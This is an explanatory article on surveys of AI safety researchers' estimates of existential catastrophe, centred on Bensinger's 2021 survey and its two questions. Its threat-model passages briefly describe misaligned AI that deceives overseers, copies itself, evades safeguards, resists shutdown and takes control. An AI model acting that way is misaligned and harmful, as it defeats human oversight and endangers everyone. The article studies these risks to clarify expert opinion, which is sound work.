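# Surveys of AI safety researchers on the probability of existential catastrophe

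## What the surveys ask and how to read their numbers

Since 2008, researchers have several times asked people who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it kills off humanity or permanently ruins its long-term future. Most respondents belong to a small professional community with two main branches. Technical AI safety researchers study how to make highly capable AI systems reliably do what is beneficial. Researchers in AI governance, or AI strategy, study policy, institutions and the likely course of AI development. Their estimates, often half-jokingly called p(doom) ("p" for probability), now circulate far outside the community. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an online panic broke out in September 2026 after millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers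 routinely discuss the odds of human extinction.

Three surveys of this community are the best known. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 responses. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked a similar group two questions in May 2021 and received 44 responses. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed its attendees in February 2026, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. Smaller polls include *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which collected guesses from participants at an Oxford conference in July 2008 but does not report how many answered, and *Conjecture internal survey* (Sala, 2023), which polled 23 employees of the AI safety company Conjecture in April 2023. These results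 are usually compared with those from machine learning researchers who publish in the main AI conferences and journals, most of whom do not work on safety. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them several times, with 2,778 participants in the autumn of 2023.

The main reason to survey safety researchers in particular is that they know the arguments. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes the debate as a series of layers: the objections that occur to anyone at once, the standard replies, the replies to those replies, and so on. He writes that until recently his own reasons for not worrying came from the first layer. People who work on the question full time have at least heard the replies to those objections.

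The people who have thought longest about AI risk are also, to a considerable degree, the people whom the arguments persuaded, so surveys of safety researchers are subject to a selection effect. Gowers put off studying the subject partly because he feared that if he came to believe in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he would feel obliged to do something about it. Someone who already suspects that the risk is large has less reason to stay away, and may well make a career of it. Those who find the arguments weak do other work, so the surveys never reach them.

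### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Such a risk threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth before its time, or to ruin for good most of its potential for "desirable future development". An existential catastrophe occurs when such a risk comes true. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett showed their respondents the 2013 wording in 2020. Bostrom's earlier *Existential Risks* (2002) described an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Because the 2013 definition adds the word "desirable", nobody can estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe without also judging which futures are worth having.

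Extinction is only one of four classes of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's scheme. Under permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never comes near the highest level of technology it could reach, perhaps because civilisation collapses and does not recover, or because a stable world regime blocks further change. Under flawed realisation, humanity reaches that level, but in a way that is dismal and cannot be repaired. Under subsequent ruination, humanity reaches it with good prospects but later ruins them permanently. Bostrom does not equate "humanity" with the biological species *Homo sapiens*. If people changed themselves so much that biologists would no longer count them as the same species, that need not be a catastrophe, and permanently preventing all such changes might itself be one.

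Disempowerment, another term in the survey questions, means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. It only partly overlaps with existential catastrophe. If AI systems take control and run the world badly for ever, the result is a flawed realisation in Bostrom's sense. If they run it in a way that humans would endorse on reflection, some respondents would say that nothing catastrophic has happened. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the technical safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a takeover by AI systems would kill a large fraction of people but probably not cause literal extinction. It adds that, on most views, whether the probability of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% should make little difference to what anyone does now. That may be right for someone choosing what to work on, but it matters when comparing surveys, because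 the difference can change an answer about extinction ninefold.

People use "x-risk" and "p(doom)" inconsistently. Gowers uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. The journalist Amanda Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) defines p(doom) the same way, while Axios uses "doom" to cover several paths to catastrophe. Two people who both quote 20% may therefore mean quite different events.

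An example shows how much the answer depends on the question. Suppose a governance researcher, Ana, sorts every possible future into six boxes that do not overlap and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The three columns on the right show how much each box contributes to her answer under three different questions.

| How the future goes | Ana's probability | Extinction by 2100 | Disempowerment by 2100 | Most of the future's value lost, at any time |
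|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 5 | – | 5 |
| AI systems take permanent control by 2100; humans survive; the future is bad | 12% | – | 12 | 12 |
| AI systems take permanent control by 2100; humans survive; the future is good | 3% | – | 3 | – |
| A dictator uses AI to make a bad regime permanent, at any time | 6% | – | – | 6 |
| AI systems cause extinction, or take control with bad results, after 2100 | 7% | – | – | 7 |
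| None of these | 67% | – | – | – |
| **Ana's answer** | | **5%** | **15%** | **30%** |

Ana gives three honest answers from one set of beliefs, and the largest is six times the smallest. Real survey questions differ in the same ways. The 2008 poll asked about extinction before 2100. The 2026 question combined extinction and permanent disempowerment before 2100, and Ana would answer 20%. Bensinger's questions set no date and concerned a future whose overall value is "drastically less than it could have been", so they are closest to the last column. Suppose Ana comes to think better of a world under AI control, and swaps the 12% and the 3%. Her last answer drops from 30% to 21%, although her beliefs about who ends up in charge, and when, have not changed.

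### Misalignment and misuse

Questions also differ in the causes of catastrophe they cover. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. In these scenarios, a system deceives its overseers, copies itself, evades safeguards and resists shutdown. Misuse means that people do great harm with AI systems that work as intended, for example by designing a biological weapon or crippling critical infrastructure. In Ana's table, the dictator is a case of misuse, and the futures in which AI systems take control are cases of misalignment.

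A person with consistent beliefs must give "misalignment or misuse" at least as high a probability as misalignment alone, because the first includes the second. The *Conjecture internal survey* had one question of each kind, so readers can compare the staff's median and mean answers with and without misuse. Most surveys have only one, so comparisons between a survey about misalignment and a survey about AI in general have to allow for the difference. Some cases fit neither label well, such as a war between great powers in which the weapons and decisions are human but the crisis would not have arisen without AI.

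Misalignment can result from poor governance as well as from gaps in technical research. Technical safety research therefore does not correspond neatly to misalignment, or governance research to misuse. For example, researchers might find out how to make an AI system do what its developers want, but a company in a hurry might not apply the method. More technical research would not prevent the resulting misalignment, but a law or an agreement among companies might. A respondent who thinks this scenario likely will give a low probability to a catastrophe from too little technical research and a high one to a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

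### Probability as a degree of belief

An answer of 10% is a judgement, not a measurement. Scientists can come close to measuring the risk from some natural hazards. They can estimate the risk from asteroids using the record of past impacts, and humanity has survived such hazards for hundreds of thousands of years. Bostrom points out that new technologies have no such record, and that the largest risks of this century may lie in speculative scenarios to which no rigorous statistical or scientific method can assign precise probabilities. He thought estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among those who had looked into it, but warned that they rest heavily on subjective judgement.

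Probability here means a degree of belief, not a frequency. A person who answers 10% regards the catastrophe as about as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may contain a hungry lion. The lion is either there or not, but it is still rational to keep out if you cannot tell. He defines probability as the belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on the available evidence. Surveys cannot meet that standard because they collect the beliefs of actual people, many of whom worked out a number only when asked.

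Shendruk objects that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. This is a fair warning about how such numbers strike the public, but it does not show that they are too high. If no data can support 10%, the same is true of 0.01%, so anyone who dismisses the risk is also relying on judgement. Bostrom gives another reason to distrust very small figures. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a one in a hundred chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is really one in ten. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of error. Someone who reasons this way will seldom give a tiny probability for anything poorly understood.

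A 10% estimate means different things to different audiences. Inside an AI company, Axios notes, it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Passengers who heard the same odds of a crash would get off the plane. The estimate also can't be checked afterwards. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them, but extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecast. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, but did not treat the answers as predictions. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team valued them as evidence of how people close to the technology perceive its risks. It is safer to read probability surveys this way too, although respondents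 who have studied the arguments for years may well know something the rest of us do not.

### From many answers to one figure

Suppose the organisers of a survey list 20 researchers and write to all of them. That list is the sample frame, and only the opinions of people on it can appear in the results. Seven people reply, so the response rate is 7 out of 20, or 35%. Their answers, from lowest to highest, are 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 95%.

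The median is the middle of the seven answers, 10%. The mean is their total, 202, divided by seven, or about 29%. The 60% and 95% answers raise the mean so much that the other five answers are all below it, but the median would be the same if those two people had said 21% and 22%. Neither figure changes much when a low answer gets lower. If the person who said 2% had said 0.01%, a risk two hundred times smaller, the median would stay the same and the mean would fall by less than a third of a percentage point.

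The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers. Statisticians have several ways to find its ends when there are so few answers. The simplest takes the median of the three answers below the middle one and the median of the three above it, which gives 5% to 60%. With a range this wide, "the median researcher says 10%" describes one person's answer, not an agreed view.

The 13 people who did not reply might have answered like the seven who did, but there are reasons to doubt it. Scott Alexander discussed earlier polls of AI experts in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, and suspected that the least speculative-minded experts might think the subject silly and not return the form. If the two lowest answers in the example had been missing, the median would have risen from 10% to 20%, and the mean to 39%. This distortion is called non-response bias.

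When a survey splits a catastrophe into parts, the medians for the parts do not generally add up to the median for the whole. Suppose three people give 1%, 5% and 20% for extinction and, in the same order, 30%, 2% and 10% for disempowerment without extinction. The medians are 5% and 10%, which suggests a combined risk of 15%. But the three people's totals are 31%, 7% and 30%, which have a median of 30%. Means do add up, so they are better for combining or comparing the parts of a breakdown, although they are sensitive to a few very high answers.

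## The 2021 survey of long-term AI risk researchers

Rob Bensinger's survey grew out of an argument about one estimate. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) set out the case for catastrophe from misaligned AI as an argument with six premises. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds much of the field, gave each premise a probability. He multiplied the six and arrived at about a 5% chance that misaligned AI systems that seek power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He was uncertain about this number. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021), his Effective Altruism Forum thread presenting the work, he mentioned that his low-end and high-end inputs gave totals from about 0.1% to 40%.

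Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley whose staff have a reputation as the field's pessimists. Two days after Carlsmith's post, he objected that a 5% estimate meant 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen, which he thought was far too confident. He suspected that the method made the estimate too low, because each extra step in an argument multiplies the total by another number below one, and the total leaves out any route to catastrophe on which one of the steps is false. Carlsmith answered that his six premises covered most of his own worry, and that leaving a claim whole can hide how many separate things must be true for it to hold. The safety researcher Paul Christiano added that an event and its absence should not be treated as equally likely by default. Most things as specific as humanity building an AI that permanently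 disempowers it don't happen, so the probability has to come from the strength of the argument that this one will.

The survey came from another part of the exchange, about what other researchers believed. Bensinger thought that public writing on AI risk kept understating their views. He pointed to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 had put the risk of a severe or even existential catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. He contrasted this with his own prediction from September 2017 that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at MIRI and four other organisations would give a probability above 10% to the claim that researchers will leave some technical safety problem unsolved and that the future will permanently and drastically lose value as a result.

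Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, asked whether Bensinger wanted to bet on the claim and doubted that it had been true even in 2017. Carlsmith replied that it did not fit what he had heard from specialists outside MIRI, and that he would like to see more public data. On 1 May Bensinger wrote that he was emailing Shah and might check with a survey, which he sent out on 3 May.

### Who received the survey

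Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, describes seven groups of recipients. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, the company behind the GPT language models. Beth Barnes of OpenAI suggested most of the latter. At five organisations he relied on a representative to pass the survey on:

- OpenAI itself
- DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London
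- the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024
- the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell
- Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, which now goes by the name Coefficient Giving

He asked the representatives to forward it to everyone who researched "long-term AI topics" or had done a lot of work on them in the past. The original plan was to survey only technical researchers and to leave out Open Philanthropy, but Shah suggested adding Open Philanthropy and people who work on strategy and forecasting.

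The survey ran until 26 May, although some people did not receive it until the 17th. Bensinger counted 44 responses from about 117 recipients, a response rate of about 38%. Only the number of recipients is an estimate. CHAI's representative gave a number from memory. FHI's representative used a list that may have included five to eight people who did not fit the description. Barnes posted the survey in an OpenAI chat channel with 85 members, told them to answer only if they fitted the description, and then guessed how many did. Removing eight people at FHI would raise the response rate only from 38% to 40%, so most of the uncertainty comes from the guess about OpenAI. Response rates were similar for people who received the survey early and late, between 28% and 30% for each wave after Bensinger excluded respondents who named no employer.

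### The questions and the answers

Both questions concerned the chance that the future will be worth "drastically less than it could have been", with no time limit. One covered this happening because humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research, and the other because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them "wanted/intended", which is close to the definition of misalignment given earlier. Bensinger planned to ask only the safety-research question, but added the misalignment question when the researcher Carl Shulman proposed something like it. Respondents could enter any probability, leave comments, name their employer, and tick boxes to show whether they had done a lot of technical safety research, a lot of governance or strategy research, or both.

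The mean answer was about 30% on the safety research question and 40% on the misalignment question, and the medians were 20% and 30%. The next section discusses the difference between the two questions. Bensinger published the anonymised answers in a spreadsheet, so anyone can see how they were distributed. The table covers 43 respondents and excludes one who gave ranges (10–50% and 10–90%).

| Answer | Safety-research question | Misalignment question |
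|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6 | 4 |
| Exactly 10% | 10 | 5 |
| Above 10%, up to 30% | 15 | 13 |
| Above 30%, up to 50% | 3 | 8 |
| Above 50% | 9 | 13 |
| **Lowest and highest** | **1.9% and 98%** | **2% and 98%** |

The answers on safety research fall into two groups. Thirty-one people answered 30% or less, twelve answered 48% or more, and nobody answered in between. The median of 20% describes the lower group fairly well but the upper group poorly. The middle half of the answers runs from 10% to 50%. The answers on misalignment are spread more evenly, and their middle half runs from 15% to 63%. People favoured round numbers. Of the 43 answers on safety research, 32 are multiples of 5%, and 10% was the most common answer.

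Bensinger plotted each respondent as a point, with colours for employers and shapes for kinds of work. The employers differ a good deal.

| Employer | Respondents | Safety-research answers | Misalignment answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 10 | 8–50% | 10–56% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 1.9–25% | 2–30% |
| MIRI | 5 | 26–98% | 66–98% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 5–25% | 6–50% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 10% and 68% | 15% and 63% |
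| DeepMind | 0 | – | – |
| None given | 17 | 3–92% | 3–95% |

On both questions, the lowest answer from MIRI is higher than the highest answer from OpenAI. These groups are tiny, and respondents who named no employer could belong to any of the organisations, including DeepMind. Even so, the table makes it hard to treat "AI safety researchers" as one population with one opinion. Survey results therefore depend heavily on how many people from each organisation answer, which is one reason the 2020 survey gave lower figures.

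Technical researchers gave higher answers than strategy researchers. The 26 people who ticked only the technical box had medians of 22.5% on safety research and 35% on misalignment. The ten who ticked only governance or strategy had medians of 12% and 16.5%. Two people ticked both boxes and six ticked neither. Four of the 26 technical researchers worked at MIRI, which raises that group's figures. The strategy group is so small that one person, who answered 80% and 95%, raises its mean considerably. No one else in that group answered above 20% on safety research.

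On 28 May, before publishing the results, Bensinger posted the questions and invited people to guess the results. One participant later scored six sets of guesses and found that five had put the median on safety research too low. Sam Clarke, who had helped to run the 2020 survey, guessed 5% for both medians.

In the thread under Carlsmith's draft, the researcher Ryan Carey found the results easy to explain. He put earlier public estimates, including those from Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours, at around 3%, and safety researchers' current estimates at around 30%. He thought that people who publish estimates keep them low to protect their own reputation or their field's, while the safety researchers' figure is subject to the selection effect. He also thought that deep learning had made everyone somewhat more worried over the previous 5 to 15 years.

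### The test of the 2017 prediction

Bensinger judged the safety-research question to be reasonably close to the claim in his 2017 prediction. To test the prediction, he selected the respondents who named one of its five organisations (MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind) and had ticked at least one of the two boxes. Of these 19 respondents, 11 (58%) gave a probability above 10%, whereas he had predicted that at least 80% would. Among the 15 who had done technical research, 10 (67%) did.

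Bensinger called this "a far cry" from what he had predicted. He thought the shortfall at least partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but he also took it as evidence against the original claim, and wrote that he should have hedged more when he repeated it in 2021. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the shortfall. If 80% of a large group held the view, a random sample of 19 would include 11 or fewer who held it only about 2% of the time, although the 19 respondents were not a random sample.

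The result depends heavily on the words "more than", because 10% is the round number that people like best. Five of the eight people who counted against the prediction had answered exactly 10%. If Bensinger had predicted that 80% would say *at least* 10%, he would have been right, with 16 of 19 (84%), or 13 of the 15 technical researchers. But shortly before the results came out, he explained in the forum thread that he had not pictured everyone clustering around 15%, and had expected many researchers to be well above 10%. He was wrong about researchers outside MIRI. All five MIRI respondents answered above 10%, but only 6 of the other 14 did, and only two of those 14 answered above 25%. These results support Carlsmith's remark that opinion outside MIRI looked different to him.

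The survey results support Bensinger's complaint about the 1–10% range from 80,000 Hours better than they support his prediction. On the misalignment question, 34 of the 43 respondents gave more than 10%. The range and the survey answers are not quite comparable, because the range covered the next 100 years and the survey had no time limit. Carlsmith's 5% estimate is even less comparable, because it stopped at 2070 and covered only AI systems that seek power. He raised it to more than 10% within about a year.

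### How firmly respondents held their numbers

Bensinger noted that many respondents called their probabilities uncertain or unstable, or said that they might answer differently with more thought. One had spent about three minutes on the survey, although they had thought about related questions for many days. Another, who answered 68% and 63%, said that a few more hours of thinking, or a change of mood, could easily move the answers by tens of percentage points. An FHI researcher who answered 20% and 40% said they were so uncertain that people should not take the numbers seriously. A strategy researcher at FHI said the probability seemed less than 10% from some perspectives and much higher from others, and that they had no considered way of combining them.

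The respondent who gave ranges described the answer as a "conscientious semi-objection". They thought something went wrong whenever they tried to name a figure. They were much happier saying that the problem was among the most valuable in the world to work on, and that those working on it should assume nobody else would solve it. They had also come to think that assigning probabilities helps people choose which cause to work on but does little for those trying to solve the problem.

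A few respondents had more settled estimates. An OpenAI researcher who answered 10% and 30% had thought about the questions for years, and their estimates had barely changed in the last two. They wondered whether they should therefore look for evidence that might change them. Another OpenAI researcher gave the lowest answer on the safety-research question, 1.9%, and took the figure quite seriously. This person thought humanity was about 94% likely to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, so the low answer did not reflect doubt that the technology would arrive.

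One reader of Bensinger's results wondered whether some of the very high answers came from a misunderstanding. Respondents might have estimated how likely a catastrophe is *if* humanity does too little safety research, when the survey was meant to measure the chance that both things happen. Another reader replied that they knew at least one person in the field who really did think a catastrophe was that likely. At least one respondent's comment supports the second reader. The respondent who answered 98% and 96% wrote of developers who do not care about the danger and still expect something other than "instant death", which describes what they believed was happening, not just a hypothetical.

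Bensinger also gave reasons to doubt the averages. People's views may have affected whether they responded. Some respondents may have been influenced by the argument on the forum, or by knowing that Bensinger worked at MIRI and thought the risk high. Two weeks after the results came out, Shah (2021) called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" in *How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, an issue of his Alignment Newsletter, and asked readers not to cite the survey with the line "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI". Another reason to avoid that line is that 30% is the median on only one of two questions, and neither question asks about doom in the sense of extinction.

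Bensinger described the survey as a one-off. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) listed six surveys of AI experts and only two of specialists in AI safety and governance.

### What counts as "drastically less"

One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, found the central phrase confusing because a future drastically less good than it might have been could still be far better than the present, or could be one in which humanity has destroyed the world. The respondent's answer was a compromise between these readings. They would have given a lower probability for destruction alone and a higher one if the question also covered wonderful futures that fall far short of what was possible.

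After the results appeared, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that "drastically" was ambiguous. If it refers to a proportion, a future 99.9% as good as the best possible one would not count as drastically worse. If it refers to an absolute amount, losing even 0.1% could count, because the future might be so large. Bensinger replied that he had meant a proportion, which was why he used the word "overall" and echoed Bostrom's definition of existential risk. The survey's title, which every respondent could see, was "Existential risk from AI". Nobody who answered the survey or read the drafts had raised this confusion, though he granted that people could have misread the question without noticing.

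The remaining question was how much of humanity's potential must be lost for the outcome to count as an existential catastrophe. Bensinger would count losing 10% of all the galaxies humanity could reach as a clear case. Another reader objected that the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for cases in which most of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains. After rereading Bostrom's work, Bensinger decided that Bostrom's usage was closer to Ord's than to his own. He was therefore glad that he had not written his own threshold into the question.

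Bensinger deliberately left vague how much of the future's value had to be lost. If a failure with advanced AI nearly always destroys more than 98% of that value, it doesn't matter whether the threshold is 50% or 80%. This reasoning works for respondents who had such failures in mind, but some were counting milder ones. An Open Philanthropy researcher who answered 50% on misalignment included futures in which AI changes human preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfies them, and was not sure the question meant to include these. An FHI researcher who also answered 50% said the figure would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Bensinger conceded that he might put a number in the question if he ran the survey again.

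## Too little safety research versus AI that does not do what was intended

Each respondent presumably understood "drastically less" the same way in both answers. The questions differ in the cause of the loss, but the two causes are harder to separate than they sound.

### What each question describes

In a note to the safety-research question, Bensinger asked respondents how likely our future is to be drastically worse than that of a world as similar to ours as possible, except that civilisation puts a huge effort into technical AI safety research. As an example of such an effort, he suggested imagining that whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for running human minds as software, lets someone gather ten thousand top researchers. They work on safety for 200 subjective years, well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and this somehow changes nothing else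 in the world. Subjective years are years as the emulated researchers experience them, and a fast computer could fit them into much less calendar time. Bensinger did not want respondents to compare our world with one that is simply given a perfect program.

The misalignment question did not specify an alternative world to compare ours with. One respondent, who answered 60% and 80% to the two questions, was unsure whether to use a world in which AI systems somehow behave as intended or one in which humanity makes a serious effort to make them do so. The respondent chose the first.

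The safety-research question is about a future that turns out drastically worse than it could have been, when a huge research effort would have prevented this. The misalignment question is about a future that turns out drastically worse because AI systems do not do what their deployers wanted. A catastrophe can fit both descriptions, only one, or neither, because the first is defined by what would have prevented the outcome and the second by what caused it.

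| What happens | R | M |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system deceives its overseers and takes control; a huge research effort would have produced a way to catch it | yes | yes |
| A company skips a safety method because of the cost, and loses control of its system; more research would not have changed its mind | no | yes |
| Two states' obedient AI systems help to bring on a nuclear war; research would have produced a way to verify a truce | yes | no |
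| A dictator's obedient AI systems keep a brutal regime in power for ever; no research would have stopped it | no | no |

### Why subtracting the answers fails

The median answers were 20% for R and 30% for M, but the difference is not necessarily a 10% risk from "other" causes. A person who gave exactly these two answers could put the chance of R and M happening together anywhere from 0 to 20%.

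| R and M together | R only | M only | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 20% | 0% | 10% | 30% |

Subtracting the two answers gives 10 points in every row, because the difference is the chance of M alone minus the chance of R alone. The 10% corresponds to an actual set of futures only in the bottom row, where misaligned AI ruins the future and a huge research effort would not have helped. Those futures are still cases of misalignment, not some other risk. Adding the two answers doesn't help either, because the sum is 50% in every row.

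The probability that R and M both happen can't be higher than the smaller answer or lower than the sum of the answers minus 100%. The lower limit is informative only when the answers add up to more than 100%. Someone who answers 80% and 70% must think there is at least a 50% chance of both, and for the person who answered 98% and 96% the minimum is 94%.

Subtracting medians can also mislead, just as adding them can. The two medians here differ by 10 points, but the median gap between each person's two answers is only 5. Of the 43 people who gave single figures, 25 gave answers within five points of each other. Twelve put M at least 20 points above R, and they account for more than four fifths of the total gap. Among the other 31, the average gap is about two points.

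Neither number measures the risk from people misusing AI systems that do what they want. A catastrophe caused this way never counts toward M, and counts toward R only if technical research would have prevented it. A respondent whose main fear is a government with perfectly obedient AI could honestly answer 1% and 2% while thinking a catastrophe more likely than not. Researchers who want an estimate of the total risk from AI need to ask for it separately, as Conjecture did in 2023 with a question that included misuse.

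An FHI researcher answered 48% to the question about too little safety research and 56% to the question about misalignment. This respondent pointed out that the people deploying AI systems may want things that are bad for the future, in which case the world might be better off if the systems did something else. They therefore read the misalignment question as being about AI systems that do things bad for the future overall. On a literal reading, their second answer would have been about 38%, lower than their first.

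### Why most respondents put misalignment higher

Twenty-nine of the 43 gave M the higher probability, nine gave equal answers, and five gave R the higher one. Bensinger had added a note saying that someone might give M the higher probability if they saw a large risk of misalignment even after a major research effort. The cause would then have to be something research cannot fix, and the respondents' comments suggest several possibilities.

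One reason for the difference is that developers might ignore the research. An FHI strategy researcher who answered 10% and 12% gave this as the whole reason for the small gap. An Open Philanthropy researcher with a much larger gap, 20% and 50%, thought that work on how AI systems are deployed was very important and assumed it did not count as technical research. A MIRI researcher who answered 26% and 66% worried that whoever builds the decisive system might apply a known solution badly or not at all. This researcher also worried that making a system safe might always make it less capable, so that competition pushes developers towards unsafe ones, and that the problem might have no solution.

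The Open Philanthropy researcher who counted futures in which AI reshapes human preferences, and answered 15% and 50%, had a specific version of the last worry, which was that human preferences may be so incoherent, and depend so much on the path by which people arrive at them, that no AI system could ever reliably satisfy them. If so, even ten thousand researchers working for 200 years would not find a solution, because none would exist.

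The largest gap in the survey, 20% for R and 90% for the other question, came from someone who thought that enough technical research was necessary but not sufficient, and that humanity needs a major effort on a much broader range of things. On this view a lack of research would be part of the cause of a catastrophe, but R covers only catastrophes that more research *alone* would have averted. If a patient needs two drugs and gets neither, neither drug alone would have saved them. Similarly, someone who thinks catastrophe almost certain could give low answers both to a question about too little research and to one about too little regulation. A low answer on R is therefore weak evidence that a respondent thinks research unimportant.

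The two answers do limit the share of misalignment catastrophes that a person can expect the huge research effort to avert. R and M together cannot be more probable than R alone, so that share is at most the first answer divided by the second. The limit is 26/66, or about 39%, for the MIRI researcher and 22% for the respondent who answered 20% and 90%. Among the twelve people with the widest gaps, it ranges from a sixth to three quarters. These limits assume two million researcher-years, so the share would presumably be smaller for any effort that somebody might really fund.

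Some gaps come from a broad reading of M. An FHI strategy researcher who answered 10% and 50% thought that humanity might need advanced AI that does broadly what people want to get close to the best possible future. If so, a future in which nobody ever builds such AI also falls short, and AI systems have, in a trivial sense, not done what people wanted because they lacked the ability. On the narrow reading that had brought this person's 50% down to about 15%, the gap shrinks from 40 points to five.

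The claim in Bensinger's failed 2017 prediction falls between R and M. It covers a problem with no solution, which R leaves out, but not a developer who ignores a solution, which M includes. On M, 15 of his 19 respondents (79%) gave answers above 10%, almost exactly the 80% he had predicted, so his choice of question for the test may explain part of the shortfall.

### When the two answers come out equal

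For an OpenAI researcher who answered 15% and 30%, the first answer depended on what the ten thousand researchers do with their 200 years. They might end by handing a blueprint to whoever is building AGI, who might or might not follow it, or they might spend the 200 years carefully building the first AGI themselves. The respondent was much more optimistic about the second case, and said that their first answer would then be basically the same as their second, or about 30%. The note doesn't spell out this detail, but the blueprint reading, which the respondent chose, fits it better because the research takes place well before AGI and nothing else in the world changes.

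On the building reading, the two answers are the same because the effort would prevent every catastrophe from misalignment and no other kind. M and R therefore cover the same catastrophes.

Another respondent, who answered 25% and 30%, reached nearly the same result without supposing that the researchers build anything. They argued that a civilisation that paused everything for such a project would be showing that it could give up some competitiveness, and that this slack would remove most of the existential risk from AI. The argument is plausible about real civilisations, but it changes the thought experiment, in which Bensinger used emulated researchers to get the research done without other changes to the world. A respondent who answered 20% to both questions noticed the same difficulty. They thought a world with a tremendous technical effort would probably put far more work into governance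 and ethics as well, and did not know how to allow for it.

Equal answers do not necessarily mean that a person carefully compared the two events and judged them to be the same. One of the nine, who answered 10% to both questions, wrote that they were not thinking too hard about the difference. Even if someone carefully assigned 50% to each event, the probability of both happening could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

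### When research comes out higher

The five people who gave R the higher probability thought that technical research could prevent catastrophes other than misalignment, or that some disasters would not involve AI failing to do what its deployers intended. A technical researcher who answered 10% and 5% reasoned that failures of coordination, including nuclear war and climate change, could make the future astronomically less valuable, and that the imagined research programme was so large that it might fix some of them by technical means. This person felt much surer of the 5% than of the 10%, because it is hard to estimate the probability of so many different failures and of research being able to fix them. Another respondent, who answered 73% and 70%, gave some weight to existential risks from AI that have technical solutions but do not come from misalignment.

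A researcher at CHAI or Berkeley, who answered 68% and 63%, read the safety-research question more broadly. They included futures in which some people do enough research but others don't know of it, don't care or apply it wrongly, and this raised their first answer. The FHI strategy researcher had excluded these futures from that question, which lowered their first answer relative to their second.

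The remaining two were at MIRI. One, who answered 80% and 70%, said that a lot depends on whether "wanted" refers to people's current values or to those they would hold after reflection. The other, who answered 98% and 96%, saw a remote possibility that developers deliberately and successfully salvage a small amount of value, orders of magnitude less than full success would have brought. M would then be false because the AI did what its deployers intended, but R would be true because better research would have achieved vastly more.

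### Whether the field is on track

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a later survey of about 125 alignment researchers, meaning technical safety researchers who work on preventing misalignment. The survey is relevant to one part of R, the expectation that researchers will not solve the problem in time. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop work for AE Studio, a technology consultancy that spends its profits on alignment research. They recruited almost all participants through a post on the forum LessWrong and promised to donate $40 to a safety organisation for each eligible response.

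Participants did not give probabilities but rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", first for their own view and then for what they thought the community believed. For the statement that current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before AGI, the most common rating was "somewhat disagree". AE Studio reports on its website that fewer than one in ten believed today's methods would solve the core problem in time. The rest include participants who chose the scale's neutral midpoint as well as those who disagreed.

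Participants also doubted that current work covers the range of plausible approaches. This matters for R because it suggests that they saw useful research still to do, rather than a hopeless problem. Most did not expect AGI within five years, so they did not think time was about to run out. They were also noticeably more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they predicted their colleagues would be, though they could still have doubted that this progress would solve the problem.

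These answers cannot be converted into a probability of catastrophe. Someone who strongly disagrees that the field is on track might still put the risk at 5%, because they expect developers to wait for a solution or think humanity could survive an imperfect one. Someone who agrees might put it at 20% because they expect developers to ignore the solution. R also depends on how bad a failure would be and whether more research would avert it, which the scale does not measure. Given the survey, low answers on R probably do not come from a general belief that the research is going well, although the 2021 and 2024 respondents were not the same group.

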